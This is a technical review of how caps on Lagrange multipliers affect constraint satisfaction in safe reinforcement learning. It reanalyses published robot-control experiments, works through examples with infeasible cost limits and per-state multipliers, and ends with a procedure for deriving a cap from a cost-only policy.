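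The driving library sets the slope κ to 5, recommends a grid search above that value, and warns that cost may fail to converge if κ is too small. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) applies a separate limit in each state, so κ has to exceed the largest multiplier in any state. In some very dangerous states the multiplier may tend to infinity, in which case no finite κ is large enough. The method therefore uses the penalised policy's action only as a starting point, which a second stage corrects.

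C3PO, the algorithm of Milosevic and colleagues, uses κ = 30 and starts the penalty before the agent reaches the limit, at a threshold that moves toward the limit during training. On a simulated car task with a limit of 25, its final cost averaged 53, while a PID-controlled Lagrangian method averaged just under 24. The limit could therefore be met, but C3PO may have exceeded it either because the penalty's slope was too small or because training got stuck. Milosevic and colleagues left a related method, P2BPO, out of one plot because its final cost was too high to fit. P2BPO replaces the hinge with a softplus, whose slope never exceeds 1 without a coefficient, and they suspect that the missing coefficient caused the high cost.

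## Experiments that vary the cap or the multiplier

In 2020, the FOCOPS paper tested six caps on six speed-limited robots and concluded that the choice of cap makes little difference. But with the lowest cap, two of the six robots finished well over their cost limits.

### FOCOPS with caps from 1 to infinity

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* trained each robot for one million samples with a cap of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10, or with no cap, and kept all other settings fixed. It reports return and cost as fractions of what an unconstrained PPO agent reached after the same amount of training. Each cost limit is half the PPO agent's cost, so a robot at its limit should have a reported cost of about 0.50.

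| Robot | Reward, cap 1 | Cost, cap 1 | Reward, cap 2 | Cost, cap 2 | Reward, no cap | Cost, no cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Humanoid | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Swimmer | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
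| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The paper calls FOCOPS largely insensitive to the cap because runs without one performed only 0.3% worse on average than runs with a cap of 2. (The rounded rewards in the table give a drop that is still only about 1%.) That comparison leaves out the cap of 1, where the average cost is 0.55 instead of 0.51. Nearly all of the difference comes from HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which exceeded their limits by 22% and 24%. Both also earned more reward than with a cap of 2, as expected if the cap was below λ*. Reward averaged over the six robots was highest with a cap of 1, so choosing the cap by reward alone would have selected 1, even though two robots exceeded their limits at that setting.

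The multiplier was almost certainly at its cap in those runs. FOCOPS takes a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01. HalfCheetah's excess is about 33 in the original cost units, so each update would raise the multiplier by about 0.33, and it would climb from zero to 1 in about three of the run's roughly 490 updates. With Swimmer's excess of about 6, it would reach 1 in about 17 updates.

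The paper gives no seed counts or confidence intervals for these tests. In its main results, which use 10 seeds, the 95% intervals were about ±0.005 for HalfCheetah's cost and ±0.03 for Swimmer's on the same scale. If the cap tests were about as noisy, the jumps of 0.14 and 0.11 between caps would be too large to be due to chance. Small differences in reward are harder to trust, because Swimmer's reward for the same configuration is 0.37 in one table and 0.35 in another.

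Ant's cost is 0.55 both with a cap of 1 and with no cap, so the cap can't be why it exceeds the target of 0.50. If Ant were 10% over its limit, an uncapped multiplier would rise by about 0.1 at every update and end up near 50, which should have slowed the robot down. The main results also put Ant just under its limit, at 102.75 against 103.12. No single divisor reconciles the cap tests with the main results. Dividing by the cost of a different PPO run might explain the 0.55, but then Ant's cost of about 0.51 under the Lagrangian version of TRPO in the same tests would be well under the limit, and the main results put it almost 5% over. The target of 0.50 is therefore only approximate, and it is safer to compare one robot across caps than to compare any robot with 0.50.

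The FOCOPS results barely change from a cap of 3 upwards. HalfCheetah's reward and cost are 0.41 and 0.47 at caps of 3, 5 and 10 and without a cap, and Humanoid's are just as constant. This is most likely because the multiplier rarely reached 3. If so, several of the tested caps never took effect, and the tests mainly show that FOCOPS didn't need a large multiplier on these tasks.

Two other experiments in the paper support the cap of 2. One trained FOCOPS with cost limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the PPO agent's cost, and the robots learned to stay within all three. A tighter limit often raises λ*, but the bound of about 1 derived from these robots' reward formulas doesn't depend on the limit, so a cap of 2 could plausibly work for all three. The other experiment had Ant and Humanoid run around a circle, with a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe strip. The cap stayed at 2 although both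 the reward and the cost had changed, and both robots finished with a cost of 49.9 against a limit of 50.

The paper also varied FOCOPS's temperature, which controls how strongly each policy update favours actions with a high combined advantage. Across ten temperatures from 0.1 to 5, average reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, while average cost stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. A poor temperature therefore reduces reward without making the policy less safe. Across both sets of FOCOPS tests, only the cap of 1 noticeably changed average cost.

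### The same caps in two Lagrangian baselines

The paper ran the same caps with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Averaged over the six robots, the three algorithms compare as follows.

| Cap | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
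| 2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

In the paper's table, going from a cap of 1 to no cap lowers average reward by 17% for PPO-Lagrangian and 21% for TRPO-Lagrangian. The appendix describes all three algorithms as not especially sensitive to the cap, but the results for these two baselines don't support that.

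With PPO-Lagrangian, a low cap mostly helped. At a cap of 1, HalfCheetah's cost was 0.49 and Swimmer's was 0.50, so neither overshot, whereas both did under FOCOPS. Hopper's reward was 0.98 at a cap of 1 and 0.73 at caps of 3 and above, for the same cost. But Swimmer's reward was only 0.28 at a cap of 1, compared with 0.40 at caps of 3 and above, where its cost was also slightly lower.

Nearly half of PPO-Lagrangian's drop in reward without a cap comes from Humanoid, where the cap is very unlikely to be responsible, so the drop is weaker evidence for caps than it appears. Humanoid's reward and cost were 0.73 and 0.52 at every cap from 1 to 10, which suggests that its multiplier never reached 1. If so, removing the cap should have changed nothing, yet the uncapped run has a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.47. Different seeds or some other change between runs would better explain this. The rest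 of the drop comes from Ant and HalfCheetah, where a large multiplier is a more plausible cause. An unconstrained HalfCheetah exceeds its limit by about 152, which would add 1.5 to the multiplier per update and take it past 10 in seven updates.

With a cap of 1, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit on the same two robots as FOCOPS, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, lowering the cap from 2 to 1 raises the cost from 0.53 to 0.68 and the reward from 0.50 to 0.70. On Swimmer, it raises the cost from 0.53 to 0.61. On the other four robots, a cap of 1 is better, because it raises the average reward from 0.53 to 0.62 without raising the cost. The six-robot averages combine these gains with the two violations.

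Swimmer under TRPO-Lagrangian also shows that a high cost doesn't prove the cap is low. Its cost rises from 0.53 at a cap of 2 to 0.67 at 3 and 0.78 with no cap, while its reward stays at or below 0.33. The robot gets less safety and less reward, so it isn't trading one for the other. Unstable policy updates under a large multiplier could cause this, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

### Why HalfCheetah and Swimmer overshoot

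In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, almost all the reward comes from speed, and speed also determines the cost. An extra unit of forward speed adds one unit of cost and one unit of reward, less a penalty for effort, so λ* is close to 1 in raw units. The reward and cost advantages should also have similar standard deviations. If both are normalised, a cap of 1 would therefore still be roughly 1 in raw units, which leaves almost no margin above λ*. The other four robots can fall, which ends the episode in the standard Gym settings. Falls make the reward advantages vary for reasons unrelated to speed, and the larger standard deviation raises the effective cap. This would explain why HalfCheetah and Swimmer overshoot the cost limit under both FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian.

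PPO-Lagrangian is the exception, and its clipping may be the reason. The paper's formula clips only the reward term, not the cost term. (It also adds the cost penalty instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.) Once an action's probability reaches the edge of the clipping band, the reward term stops pushing it further, but the cost term can still push it back. Cost then has more influence than the multiplier alone suggests, so a cap of 1 could be enough. FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian don't clip the reward term this way. PPO-Lagrangian also learned less well on HalfCheetah in the main results, so it may have gained less from extra speed.

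It is also unclear whether the two robots would have stayed over their limits permanently. If the effective cap was slightly above λ*, cost would still fall, but slowly. The training code reduces the policy's learning rate to zero over the run, so cost could have stopped falling before it reached the limit. If the effective cap was below λ*, more training wouldn't help. Curves of the multiplier and cost over time, together with the standard deviations of the advantages, could distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report them for the cap tests.

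### The same caps in a second set of runs

In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), Yang, Ji and colleagues reran these algorithms on four of the same robots to compare them with their own method, CUP. They list the caps from the FOCOPS paper (2 for FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian, 1 for PPO-Lagrangian) and the same learning rate for the multiplier. The next table compares the raw costs.

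| Robot (limit) | FOCOPS, 2020 | FOCOPS, rerun | PPO-Lagrangian, 2020 | PPO-Lagrangian, rerun | TRPO-Lagrangian, 2020 | TRPO-Lagrangian, rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant (103) | 102.8 | 101.3 | 98.8 | 112.5 | 107.8 | 131.1 |
| Hopper (83) | 81.8 | 102.3 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 40.4 |
| Humanoid (20) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 22.9 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 25.3 | 26.5 | 24.7 | 54.9 | 28.6 | 49.6 |

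With the same listed cap, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Swimmer was almost exactly at the limit in 2020 but more than twice the limit in the rerun. The two sets of runs used different batch sizes (2,048 and 5,000 samples) and different code for the Lagrangian baselines. Yang and colleagues took those baselines from the code OpenAI published with Safety Gym, where the listed caps may have worked differently or had no effect. They also averaged cost over the last 500 iterations, but their plots cover about 500 in total, so the averages may include early training.

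The FOCOPS rerun used the original code, so it is more surprising that Hopper's cost was 23% over the limit. An excess of 19 would raise the multiplier by 0.19 per update, enough to reach the cap of 2 in about ten updates, so the multiplier was probably at the cap for much of the run. In the 2020 tests, Hopper met its limit with every cap. A cap of 2 evidently stopped being high enough because of the change in batch size or some other difference that neither paper identifies.

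### Fixed multipliers on Safety-Gymnasium tasks

A multiplier held at its cap acts as a fixed weight on cost, so experiments with fixed multipliers show roughly what a low cap would do. The largest such study exists in two versions. In the first, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained Point, a simple robot that can only turn and move forward or backward, on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite modelled on Safety Gym. They tried 25 fixed multipliers per task, with 10 seeds each and 10 million steps per run, and took λ* to be the value at which cost crossed the limit of 25.

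They plot λ* instead of tabulating it. They rank the tasks, from least to most complex, as Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1. λ* rises across the first three but falls for Push1, so even a task's difficulty is a poor guide to its λ*. The ranges they tested give a rough idea of how large λ* is.

| Task | Largest multiplier tested | λ* compared with the previous task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle1 | 2 | – |
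| Goal1 | 7.5 | Higher |
| Button1 | 8 | Higher |
| Push1 | 3 | Lower |

On Goal1, 15 of the 25 values were 4 or higher, which suggests that cost crossed the limit somewhere in that range. If so, a cap of 2 would be high enough for Circle1 but would leave the robot over its limit on Goal1, even though the two tasks use the same robot, library and cost limit. A single cap for all four tasks would have to exceed λ* for Button1, which would make it several times higher than necessary for Circle1. This is acceptable in principle for an adaptive multiplier, because λ can settle below the cap, but the cap would then give less protection against overshoot on the easier tasks.

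The first version did not correct for the scales of reward and cost, which Spoor and colleagues name as one of its main limitations. The revised version of March 2026 rescales the gradients and covers eight tasks. Of the study's 2,480 training runs, 2,000 swept fixed multipliers and the other 480 compared the best fixed multiplier with two adaptive ones, the plain dual update and a PID controller. λ* still varied between tasks after the rescaling. This is stronger evidence against a universal cap than the first version gave, because differences in reward scale no longer explain the variation.

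In a smaller test on the circle task, the revised study also tried 15 multipliers from 0.1 to 10 with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience instead of collecting a fresh batch for each update. SAC's curve of return against cost had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. Since λ* is the slope of that curve, a cap tuned for one algorithm may not suit the other, even on the same task. The test used only five seeds, and Spoor and colleagues call the result preliminary.

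A fixed multiplier only approximates a saturated one, because an adaptive multiplier starts near zero and lets the agent learn to earn reward first. In the first version, the plain dual update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier on Circle1 and Goal1 and exceeded it on Button1 and Push1. The final policy therefore depends on the multiplier's path as well as its final value, so a run that saturates at 2 might end with a somewhat different cost from one that holds the multiplier at 2 throughout.

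The listed settings for the dual update include no cap, and they match those that gave a ceiling of about 17.5 earlier, well above any value in the sweep. Even so, in longer runs with six seeds, once the agents had reached the cost limit, they exceeded it in 21% to 47% of the remaining time steps, depending on the task. These violations come from oscillation, since no cap was holding the multiplier down.

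The PID controller capped the multiplier at 100, yet on Goal1 it never brought cost down to the limit. The cap was probably irrelevant, because both of the controller's active gains were 0.0001, so a steady excess cost of 30 would add only 0.003 to the multiplier per update. At 20,000 steps per update, the multiplier would take 20 million steps to reach 3, and Goal1 probably needs more than that. Comparing these runs by their listed caps is therefore misleading, since the small gains kept the PID multiplier well below its cap. But the same gains reduced the share of time over the limit from 45% to 17% on Circle1 and from 21% to 2% on Push1.

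In the first version, Spoor and colleagues also found that return rose almost linearly with cost on the four tasks. A cap slightly below λ* does the most harm when the relationship has this shape. They didn't know whether it came from the design of these tasks' rewards and costs.

### A reported cap of 0.2 in CUP

The clearest account of a cap disabling a safety method is GoodEureka's September 2025 report that SafePO's CUP behaved like plain PPO at a cap of 0.2. It is also the weakest evidence, because it has not been replicated, is based on one run on Goal1 with one seed, and includes no comparison run with a higher cap.

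The CUP paper gives some reason to suspect the cap. Its printed update rule keeps the multiplier non-negative and sets no upper limit, but its table of settings for the simulated robots lists a maximum of 2, ten times the report's 0.2. Yang and colleagues also plot the multiplier during training for five robot tasks. The vertical axis runs to 0.04 for a Humanoid that has to run in a circle, 0.3 for Humanoid under a speed limit, 0.4 for Ant, 0.8 for Hopper and 2 for Swimmer. If the curves come near the tops of their axes, a cap of 0.2 would have limited the multiplier on four of the five tasks. On Swimmer the multiplier may also have reached the paper's own cap of 2, but probably not for long, because the average cost there was 23.3, under the limit of 24.5.

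Yang and colleagues interpret a larger multiplier as a sign of a harder task. This interpretation is doubtful when tasks differ in reward and cost scales. CUP's multiplier is also hard to compare with the others in this section, because CUP's second step has no reward term, as OmniSafe's code shows.

The CUP paper doesn't test different caps. Its sensitivity tests vary two other penalty settings and the cost limit, and it reports stable results for all three. On the Safety Gym version of Goal1, CUP averaged a cost of 24.7 against a limit of 25, so the method itself can meet the limit on a very similar task. It exceeded the limit on the other three Safety Gym tasks, with costs of 26.7, 29.4 and 30.8. Yang and colleagues don't plot the multiplier for these tasks, so it's unclear whether a cap contributed.

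The second possible cause of the problem in GoodEureka's run is early stopping, which usually cut the cost-reducing second step to one update. The posted configuration lists 40 learning iterations, so if the second step has the same limit, early stopping usually skipped nearly all of its updates. A higher cap would put more weight on cost in each update but wouldn't increase the number of updates. Four runs per seed would separate the two causes, with caps of 0.2 and 2, each with and without early stopping in the second step.

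## Caps when no policy can meet the constraint

Raising a cap brings cost down to the limit only if some policy can meet it. If none can, the dual function has no minimum, so the optimal multiplier λ* doesn't exist and no cap is high enough. Even when some policy can meet the limit, bounds based on slack become unreliable as the slack approaches zero.

### From a little slack to none

In the three-action example, λ* and the exact slack bound both stay at 3 as d approaches zero. But a designer who has to estimate the return given up also divides any error in that estimate by the slack, which equals d for the safe action, so a given error changes the bound more as d shrinks.

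| Cost limit d | λ* | Slack bound | Slack bound if the return given up is overestimated by 1 | Crude bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 103 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 3 or more | undefined | undefined | undefined |

At d = 0 any multiplier of 3 or more is still optimal, so a cap of 4 would be harmless, but only because the frontier of return against cost has a finite slope at zero cost. If the best return at cost c were 20√c, λ* would be 10/√d, which is 10 at d = 1 and 100 at d = 0.01. At d = 0 the dual function would be 100/λ, which falls towards zero as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite λ would be optimal even though the constrained problem would still have a solution. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) assumes the Slater condition, so its theorem covers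 neither case at d = 0.

With a limit of zero, λ can also never decrease, because costs are never negative and measured cost therefore can't fall below the limit. If exploration makes the agent take the moderate action 1% of the time, the average cost is 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, λ then rises by 0.002 per update throughout training, even though the safe action meets the limit exactly.

### A limit below every policy's cost

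With d = −1, no policy can meet the constraint, because the cost is never negative. The problem is equivalent to a more realistic one in which every action has 1 extra unit of unavoidable cost and the limit is 0. The dual function is the largest of −λ, 6 − 3λ and 10 − 7λ. Above λ = 3 it equals −λ, so it decreases without bound as λ grows. This is consistent with Paternain and colleagues' convention that an infeasible problem has a best return of −∞.

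With a learning rate of 0.1, λ passes 3 on the eighth update. The agent then takes the safe action, whose cost still exceeds the limit by 1, so λ keeps rising by 0.1 per update. It reaches 102.4 after 1,000 updates and 1,002.4 after 10,000. The growth above 3 doesn't help, because the agent's cost is already as low as possible.

The cap still matters when the limit is infeasible. With a cap of 0.5, the agent takes the fast action and exceeds the limit by 7. With a cap of 2, it takes the moderate action and exceeds the limit by 3, and with any cap above 3, it takes the safe action and exceeds the limit by 1. A cap of 4 therefore gives the smallest possible violation and stops the multiplier from growing when further growth wouldn't reduce the violation. The cap has to exceed the return gained per unit of cost by leaving the lowest-cost policy, which can be finite even though λ* isn't.

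### Four causes of the same saturated multiplier

A multiplier can saturate whether or not the limit is feasible. The next table lists four situations with a cap of 2 that all produce the same λ, policy and cost.

| Situation | d | λ | Action | Cost | λ without the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cap is below λ* | 1 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | Settles around 3 |
| No policy can meet the limit | −1 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | Rises forever |
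| The network can't represent the safe action | 1 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | Rises forever |
| The agent hasn't yet learned the safe action | 1 | 2 | Moderate | 2 | Rises until the agent learns it, then falls |

A cap is most useful when the agent is still learning to be safe. Suppose the agent discovers the safe action after 1,000 updates. An uncapped λ has by then reached about 101, and since the safe action is only 1 under the limit, λ needs about 980 more updates to fall back to 3. Until then, the agent takes only the safe action and earns 0 instead of 3. With a cap of 4, λ falls back to 3 in 10 updates. With a cap of 2, the agent keeps taking the moderate action even after it discovers the safe one, because the moderate action still scores higher.

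Whether a network can represent a safe enough policy depends partly on slack, the amount by which a policy's cost falls below the limit. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a small error in every state, and they bound how much that error changes which states the agent visits. With a total error of 0.001 per state, a discount factor of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, their bound allows the network's discounted cost to be up to 5 higher than that of the policy it imitates, out of a maximum of 100. If some policy has slack of at least 5, the network can meet the limit. With less slack, the bound doesn't guarantee this, but the network may still meet the limit because 5 is a worst case.

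A less capable network may also need a larger multiplier for a limit that it can meet. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) reports this for a simulated navigation task in which a policy defined by two small matrices replaced one built from 441 basis functions. But the task also changed, with episodes of 100 steps instead of 20 and one obstacle instead of five, so the policy class may not be the only cause. The size of a multiplier is also hard to interpret by itself. On the paper's original task, with the same policy class and the same 95% safety requirement, the time-averaged multiplier settled at about 20 with one gradient estimator and about 10 with a less noisy one.

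The growth of an uncapped multiplier is more informative. Each dual update raises λ by at least the learning rate η times the current excess, since the projection at zero can only increase the result. Adding this up over K updates gives

average excess ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

Chen and colleagues use this step to prove that their algorithm meets its constraint on average. If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side of the inequality goes to zero as training continues. At d = −1, the bound after 1,000 updates is 102.4/100 = 1.024, which exactly equals the average excess. With λ capped at 4, the agent takes the same actions and the average excess is still 1.024, but the formula gives 4/100 = 0.04. The inequality fails because the clamp discards positive steps, so a bounded multiplier is evidence that the constraint is met only if the code does not cap it.

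### A multiplier for each state

An ordinary CMDP limits only the average cost, so an agent can be safe from most starting states and reliably unsafe from a few. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (FAC; Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the expected cost from each starting state to stay within the limit d where possible. This needs one multiplier per state, so FAC trains a second network to output λ(s) for each state s. It raises λ(s) where the policy's predicted cost exceeds the limit and lowers it elsewhere.

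Some states are infeasible, meaning that no policy can satisfy the constraint from them. In Ma and colleagues' emergency braking example, a car can slow down by at most 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car hits it at 10 m/s even with full braking. The excess in such a state is always positive, so λ(s) grows without limit. Ma and colleagues therefore read the network's output as a map of feasibility. The multiplier is zero where the constraint is inactive, finite where it is active, and infinite where the state is infeasible. In practice, they treat values above a heuristic threshold as infinite.

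The threshold can misclassify states in both directions. The multiplier update uses the current policy's cost, so λ(s) also rises in states where a better policy could meet the constraint. λ*(s) may also be very large in states that are only just feasible, such as at 20 m/s and 41 metres from the obstacle, where the car can barely stop in time. If λ*(s) grows without bound towards the edge of the feasible region, no threshold separates feasible states from infeasible ones.

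### A cap with a stated purpose

In Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, the cap on λ(s) is part of the argument. A safety certificate is a function φ that assigns low values to safe states and higher values to dangerous ones. The agent must keep φ at or below zero or, where φ is positive, choose an action that lowers it by a set amount m. Writing s′ for the next state, the excess in state s is

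e(s) = φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − m, 0),

and the constraint is e(s) < 0. A poor certificate makes this impossible in some states. One based only on distance, for example, gives a low value to a car that is still far from an obstacle but already too fast to stop. The method therefore learns φ together with the policy, and needs a training signal that points to the states without a safe action.

The Lagrangian for this problem, which the policy minimises, is the average over states of −V(s) + λ(s)e(s), where V(s) is the expected return from s. The lemma clips λ(s) to [0, λ_max] and requires λ_max to exceed λ*(s) in every state that has a safe action. The proof considers two kinds of state:

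1. If s has a safe action, then λ*(s)e(s) = 0 at the optimum, because either the constraint is exactly met or its multiplier is zero.
2. If s has no safe action, e(s) is positive and λ*(s) tends to infinity. Clipping sets it to λ_max, so the state contributes λ_max e(s).

Averaging over all states gives

L = λ_max J(φ) + Δ,

where J(φ) is the average of the positive part of e(s) and Δ is the average of −V(s). Without the clip, L would be infinite whenever the agent could encounter an infeasible state, and it couldn't rank certificates. With it, L is finite and λ_max is the weight on the remaining violation, as in a hinge penalty. Multipliers at the cap mark the states where the certificate needs to change.

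Two of the lemma's assumptions are doubtful. It requires a λ_max above every feasible state's multiplier, which doesn't exist if those multipliers are unbounded near the edge of the feasible region. It also treats Δ as independent of φ, which is true for a fixed policy, but a new certificate allows different actions and so changes the best return. Suppose one certificate leaves no violation and allows a return of 3, while another leaves an average violation of 0.5 and allows a return of 6. With λ_max = 2, L is −3 for the first and −5 for the second, so minimising L selects the second, which leaves some states infeasible. With λ_max = 10, L is −3 and −1, so minimising L selects the first. The value of λ_max can affect which certificate the method learns, but the paper's table of settings doesn't list it.

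Across six Safety Gym environments with five seeds each, the method was the only one to learn policies with zero violations. The baselines, including PPO-Lagrangian with its limit set to zero, all kept incurring costs. In 100 simulated runs of a simpler avoidance task, the agent encountered infeasible states in 15% of runs with the initial certificate and 1% with the learned one. A hand-designed certificate gave 30%, and one based on distance alone gave 100%. None of these experiments varies λ_max, so they support the method as a whole and not any particular cap.

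### Stabilising a multiplier network

Multiplier networks are harder to train than a single λ. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang and colleagues) used driving simulations to compare FAC with a single adaptive multiplier and with a fixed weight of 5 on any predicted cost above the limit. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Speed limit: reward | Speed limit: cost | Traffic: success rate | Traffic: cost |
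| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single multiplier | 566 | 7.3 ± 3.1 | 0.74 | 9.2 ± 4.9 |
| FAC, one multiplier per state | 632 | 7.8 ± 5.2 | 0.68 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| Fixed weight of 5 | 685 | 5.4 ± 0.5 | 0.73 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |

FAC had the lowest average cost in traffic, but on the speed-limit task its cost had the widest confidence interval of the three. The fixed weight has the same effect in every state over the limit as a multiplier network saturated at 5. It came close to FAC or did better on both tasks, so learning a separate weight for each state gained little here.

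Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the instability to the way networks generalise. Raising λ(s) near a hazard also raises it in neighbouring safe states, and once the policy stops visiting a hazard, later updates can erase the multiplier there. The first of two changes in their method, ALaM, is a squared penalty on the predicted cost F(s), with weight ρ. Where the constraint is active, the total weight on cost becomes λ(s) + ρF(s). At ρ = 5, a violation of 0.5 immediately adds 2.5 to the weight, and the addition disappears with the violation, much like the proportional term of a PID controller. The code raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5, but λ(s) has no cap.

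The second change trains the multiplier network by regression. Every 200 policy steps, the program computes the target max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0) for a batch of states and takes five small gradient steps towards it. Where the target is positive, the first step has the same direction as ordinary dual ascent, so any advantage must come from holding the target fixed for the remaining steps, which lets later steps correct any overshoot.

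ALaM was tested with soft actor-critic on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. The tasks covered speed limits, navigation, circling and pressing buttons, with robots from a simple point to a four-legged ant. Averaged over the last 10% of training and normalised by task, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost among eight methods. FAC's network oscillated heavily, and the PID-controlled multiplier was steadier but often had lower returns. Replacing the regression with ordinary dual ascent brought back some of the oscillation. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate final scores, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was on each task. Training for only 4 million steps may also have put the on-policy baselines at a disadvantage, since Ray and colleagues trained such methods for at least 10 million.

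ALaM makes the multipliers steadier but doesn't give them a finite value in infeasible states. The experiments relax the limit on F(s) from zero to 0.1, but a robot already inside a hazard immediately incurs a cost of 1, so F(s) is at least 1 and no action can meet the limit. If the robot needs 3 steps to get out, F(s) is about 3, and at ρ = 5 the target is about 15 above the current multiplier. If it needs 10 steps, the gap is about 48. This would explain why the paper's heat maps show lower multipliers inside obstacles at higher speeds, where the robot leaves sooner. Those values may reflect how fast λ(s) was growing when training stopped rather than an optimum.

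The convergence proof doesn't cover these states. It assumes that return and cost are bounded, continuous and suitably concave or convex, then measures the distance from the current multiplier to an optimal one. The three-action example at d = −1, with mixtures allowed, satisfies those assumptions but has no optimal multiplier.

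## Choosing a cap and checking whether it binds

Before choosing a cap, a designer can measure how much slack a task allows by running one extra training run in which the agent is trained only to minimise cost.

### Deriving a cap from a cost-only policy

1. Train the network to minimise cost, with the same algorithm and training length as the real run, then freeze the policy.
2. Run the frozen policy for n new episodes. If their costs have average c̄ and standard deviation s, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the slack is ξ_low = d − c̄ − 1.645s/√n.
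3. Bound the return that this policy gives up. One option is the return of an unconstrained agent minus the return of the frozen policy, because no safe policy can earn more than the best unconstrained one. Call the difference G.
4. Set B = 2G/ξ_low. The factor of two is the customary margin for the violation lemma.
5. Convert B to the code's units, for example by dividing it by σ_R if the code standardises only the reward advantages.

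Step 2 needs new episodes, because a checkpoint chosen for its low measured cost probably has a higher expected cost than the episodes used to select it showed. If the unconstrained agent didn't reach its best possible return, G may be too small, and the full range of possible returns is a safer choice. If ξ_low is zero or negative, the data don't support any finite cap.

The slack in step 2 is the margin of one particular policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes this known margin from the largest slack any policy can achieve, which the learner doesn't know. The known margin is at most the largest slack, so it still gives a valid bound on λ*.

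With several cost limits, one policy has to stay under all of them, and ξ is its smallest slack across those limits. The bound then applies to the sum of the multipliers. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) both prove that strong duality still holds when this sum is restricted to at most L/ρ, where L is the episode length and ρ is the largest achievable slack. That result concerns the optimal value, and policies that violate a limit may still tie with the best safe policy at that value, so the margin in step 4 is still needed.

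### How a small slack inflates the cap

Suppose every episode of the three-action example also has an unavoidable cost with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. Raising each limit by 4 leaves λ* unchanged. The safe action is the cost-only policy, and the fast action gives G = 10. For simplicity, the table assumes that the measured average cost is exactly 4.

| Cost limit | Slack | λ* | Cap if slack is known | Cap from 1,600 episodes | Cap from 100 episodes |
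| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 24 | 58 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 60 | None |

With 100 episodes, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.66 below the estimated slack in every row. Using that lower value raises the cap by 28% when the slack is 3 and nearly triples it when the slack is 1. When the slack is 0.5, the interval includes zero. Keeping the increase below 25% takes about 1,100 episodes at a slack of 1 and about 4,300 at a slack of 0.5. In Safety Gym, where episodes last 1,000 steps, 1,100 episodes would be about a ninth of a 10-million-step training run.

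Even with the slack known exactly, the cap of 20 is far above λ* = 3, because the unconstrained return is a loose upper bound on the best safe return. A saturated run can provide a tighter bound. Its Lagrangian value, J_R − B(J_C − d), estimates g(B), the dual function at the cap, which is never below the best safe return. With a limit of 5 and a cap of 2, the agent takes the moderate action and g(2) = 6 − 2 × 1 = 4. Using 4 instead of the unconstrained return of 10 lowers the cap from 20 to 8. This only works if the saturated run found the best policy for its multiplier.

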